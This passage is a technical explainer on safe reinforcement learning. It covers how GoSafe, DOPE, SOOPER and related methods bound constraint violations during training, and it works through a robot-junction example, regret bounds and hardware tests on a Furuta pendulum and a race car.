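The gap between two safe regions can also lie in a controller's settings. Suppose a controller balances a pole when its gain, the strength of its response, is between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.6 and 0.9, but drops the pole at gains in between. SafeOpt, an earlier algorithm, certifies settings much as Wachi and Sui certify states. If it starts at 0.2, it can test nearby gains but never gets past 0.3, so it misses the second region even if the controller works better there.

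Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, point out that SafeOpt treats each trial as if nobody could interrupt it. A robot moves through many states before it fails, so there is often time to step in. Their method has three stages:

1. It runs SafeOpt from the robot's normal starting state.
2. It varies the starting state as well, to learn from which states the known settings can keep the robot safe. Those settings then serve as backup policies.
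3. It tries untested settings from anywhere in the range. If the robot reaches the edge of the region where a backup is known to work, the backup takes over.

If a trial in the third stage ends without an intervention, GoSafe treats the new setting as safe and explores around it. In the example, a trial at 0.45 would start to tip the pole, and the backup at 0.2 would keep it from falling. A trial at 0.7 would succeed, and GoSafe could then explore the second region. GoSafe can later repeat an interrupted trial if the region with a known backup has grown enough.

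Baumann and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no GoSafe trial violates a constraint. The proof requires safe initial settings, safety and reward functions that change gradually, and continuous monitoring of the robot's state. GoSafe also finds the best setting if the robot's whole path under that setting stays inside the region the method can learn without risking a failure.

This last condition matters for penalised routes because the robot can't pass through bad states, even though GoSafe can skip bad settings. If the best policy crosses a forbidden floor to reach a safe area, the backup takes over at the edge of the floor, and GoSafe records the trial as a failure.

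GoSafe was tested on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances on the end of a rotating arm, and had to choose two gains. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, it began its global search. The backup interrupted most of the global search trials, but the search eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better reward. The pole never fell in several runs of the whole procedure. A competing method that only discourages failures found a similar optimum in 28 trials in one run and 18 in another, but it failed 10 times in the first run and 7 times in the second.

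GoSafe therefore needed over a hundred extra trials to avoid a handful of failures and improve the controller slightly. That is worthwhile if each failure breaks an expensive robot. But the test involved only two settings, and the number of trials could grow quickly with more. The pendulum's sensors also took only 50 readings a second, so the backup had to take over earlier than the theory requires.

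### Why learning needs a safe starting policy

If the rule is a cost budget instead of a ban on certain states, "no violation" means that every policy the agent uses in training must have an expected cost within the budget. A schedule that starts with a loose budget would break this rule. Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) explain in *DOPE* that an agent can't guarantee this if it starts out knowing nothing about its environment, because it has to try actions of unknown cost, and some of the policies it tries may exceed the budget.

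They therefore assume that the agent has a *baseline policy* whose expected cost is known and below the budget. The baseline doesn't have to perform well. But the agent can't learn enough about the environment by following only the baseline, because a cautious policy never visits many of the states the agent needs to learn about.

### Violations that cancel out on paper

A proof about violations in training also depends on how it adds them up. Let J_C(π_k) be the expected cost of the policy in run k, and d the budget. Two possible totals over K runs are

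$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(0,\; J_C(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

In the first total, runs below the budget offset runs above it. With a budget of 2, the robot at the junction has a multiplier that keeps switching it between crossing and version A. Over 1,000 runs, it crosses 539 times at a cost of 3.71, exceeding the budget by 1.71 each time, and takes A 461 times, leaving 2 unused each time. The excess and the unused budget each add up to about 922, so the first total is about 0 and the second is about 922. This learner would satisfy a theorem that bounds only the first total, although more than half of its policies exceed the budget.

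As with a limit on average cost, letting cautious runs offset violations may be suitable for wear but not for injuries, because a later cautious run doesn't undo an injury.

Bura and colleagues use the second total and prove that their algorithm, DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), keeps it at 0 with high probability. The price is lost reward. They measure this by regret, which compares the agent with the best policy that stays within the budget:

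$$R(K) \le \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{S H^3}{d - d_b}\sqrt{AK}\right)$$

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in a run and d_b the baseline's expected cost. The symbol Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. The regret grows with the square root of the number of runs, K, so a hundred times as many runs lead to only ten times the total loss and a tenth of the average loss per run. OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm without a safety requirement, has a regret bound that also grows with the square root of K, but its violations can grow at the same rate.

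DOPE raises its cost estimate for actions it has rarely tried. This would discourage the agent from exploring, so DOPE also adds a bonus to the reward for those actions and plans with the most favourable model that fits the data. Early in training, the cost estimates may be so high that no policy appears to stay within the budget, and the agent follows the baseline. The length of this phase is proportional to 1/(d − d_b)², where d is the budget and d_b is the baseline's cost. Halving the gap between them makes the phase four times as long and doubles the bound on regret.

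An agent of this kind can discover a penalised route. Suppose the baseline at the junction is version A, the budget is 5, and the agent's pessimistic estimate of the cost of crossing is 20. Because the budget applies to the expected cost, the agent can cross in a quarter of its runs and collect data each time. When the estimate has fallen to 10, it can cross in half of its runs, and when the estimate is below 5, it can cross every time. If each step on the rough floor were a violation in itself, the agent could never make the first crossing.

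In simulations of two small problems, with 20 repeats each, DOPE never exceeded the limit. OptCMDP exceeded it substantially in both, although it also learned fastest in one of them, a media-streaming task. Another safe algorithm, OptPess-LP, was so pessimistic that it used the baseline for long stretches. The theory behind DOPE covers only problems with a finite number of states, and one of the test problems had only three states.

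### A cautious policy to fall back on

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use similar ideas for robots with continuous positions and speeds. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts from a *prior policy*, a cautious policy that the designer has trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent follows a new policy for as long as it could still hand over to the prior policy without exceeding the budget. Before each action, it checks whether

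$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^{\tau}c_{\tau} + \gamma^{t}\,\bar{Q}_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

The first term is the cost so far. The second is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. SOOPER makes this estimate pessimistic by adding an allowance wherever its learned model of the environment is uncertain. If the total is too high, the prior policy chooses the action instead.

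Suppose the budget at the junction is 5 and the prior policy always retreats to version A, which has no cost. Each penalised step costs 1, and the agent adds an allowance of 2 for its uncertainty. With more data, the allowance falls to 1:

| Next step | Cost so far | Total with an allowance of 2 | Total with an allowance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Second | 1.00 | 3.85 | 2.90 |
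| Third | 1.95 | 4.66 | 3.76 |
| Fourth | 2.85 | 5.42 | 4.57 |

With an allowance of 2, the prior policy takes over before the fourth step, and the robot retreats when it is one step from the safe area. With an allowance of 1, the robot can finish the crossing. But it has never taken the fourth step, so the allowance for that step falls only if the model can generalise from the first three. With a budget of 3, no amount of data would let the robot cross, because the true penalty for crossing is 3.71.

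The agent trains its new policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated run ends as soon as the prior policy would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid handovers when it can earn more reward by itself.

At the junction, this reward alone wouldn't lead the robot to try crossing. As long as the prior policy takes over before the fourth step, an attempt has a return of at most 8.1, while going straight to A has a return of 10. SOOPER therefore adds a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain. The bonus gives the robot a reason to start crossing even while going to A has the higher return, and the data it collects can reduce the allowance that stops it from crossing. Several earlier methods instead expand the safe region in a separate phase, during which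 they ignore the task's reward.

Wendl and colleagues prove that every policy used in training stays within the budget with high probability, and that regret grows more slowly than the number of runs. They assume that the environment's dynamics are smooth and that the agent's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable. They also assume that, from every state, the prior policy's expected penalty is no higher than the best policy's. This last assumption holds at the junction because retreating incurs no penalty. If the robot had to walk back over the rough floor, then after three penalised steps retreating would incur more penalty than going on, and the proof wouldn't apply.

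The simulated experiments covered five tasks. In each, training began with a prior policy learned under slightly wrong dynamics and continued under the true dynamics, with five repeats. In every task, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training and performed at least as well as any other method that did so. It also worked with camera images as input, and with a prior policy trained only on recorded data.

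The hardware test is more convincing, because no simulator captures every delay and disturbance. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Its prior policy came from a simulator. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout all five repeats.

"Safe" still refers to the expected cost here, so a single run can exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work limits on particular states and learning without resets between runs. Their tests don't include a task in which the agent must incur a cost to reach lasting safety, so SOOPER's behaviour at the junction is inferred from its rules rather than observed in an experiment.

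### Other 2026 methods with guarantees

An allowance for uncertainty can be larger than necessary, and an exploration bonus needs tuning. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces both. The agent draws several models of the environment that fit its data and accepts a policy only if the policy's expected cost is within the budget in all of them. Suppose the expected cost of crossing is 3.5 in one model, 4 in a second and 6 in a third. With a budget of 5, the agent can't cross every time until new data rule out the third model.

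The agent has to collect a minimum amount of information in each run instead of receiving a bonus. If the policy with the highest reward already provides enough, the agent follows it unchanged. The method comes with a proof that the agent stays within the budget with high probability and finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of runs. The method needs at least one policy that is safe by some margin in every environment the agent considers possible at the start.

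The guarantee also requires enough sampled models for at least one to be close to the truth. Suppose a sample has a 10% chance of being close enough on each state variable, independently of the others. For 95% confidence, the agent needs about 29 samples with one state variable, 3,000 with three and 30 billion with ten. The paper reports that far fewer were enough in practice, but the proof doesn't cover such small numbers.

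The method by Yun and colleagues, which kept the simulated vehicle in its lane, gives a stronger guarantee, that every state stays safe, but it also requires the designer to know the dynamics exactly, which is a stronger assumption. A simple controller holds the system in a small region around a resting point, and only this region needs a proof in advance. A learned backup policy returns the system to the region from further away. The method simulates this policy before each action, so the policy doesn't need a general proof of safety.

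The agent may enter any state from which the backup policy can bring it back within a fixed time without leaving the safe set. A faster backup policy therefore lets it explore more, and Yun and colleagues report that learned backup policies covered much larger areas than hand-designed ones. But as with the Gaussian-process shield, the agent cannot reach the area beyond a forbidden rough floor, in this case even though it knows exactly how to get there.
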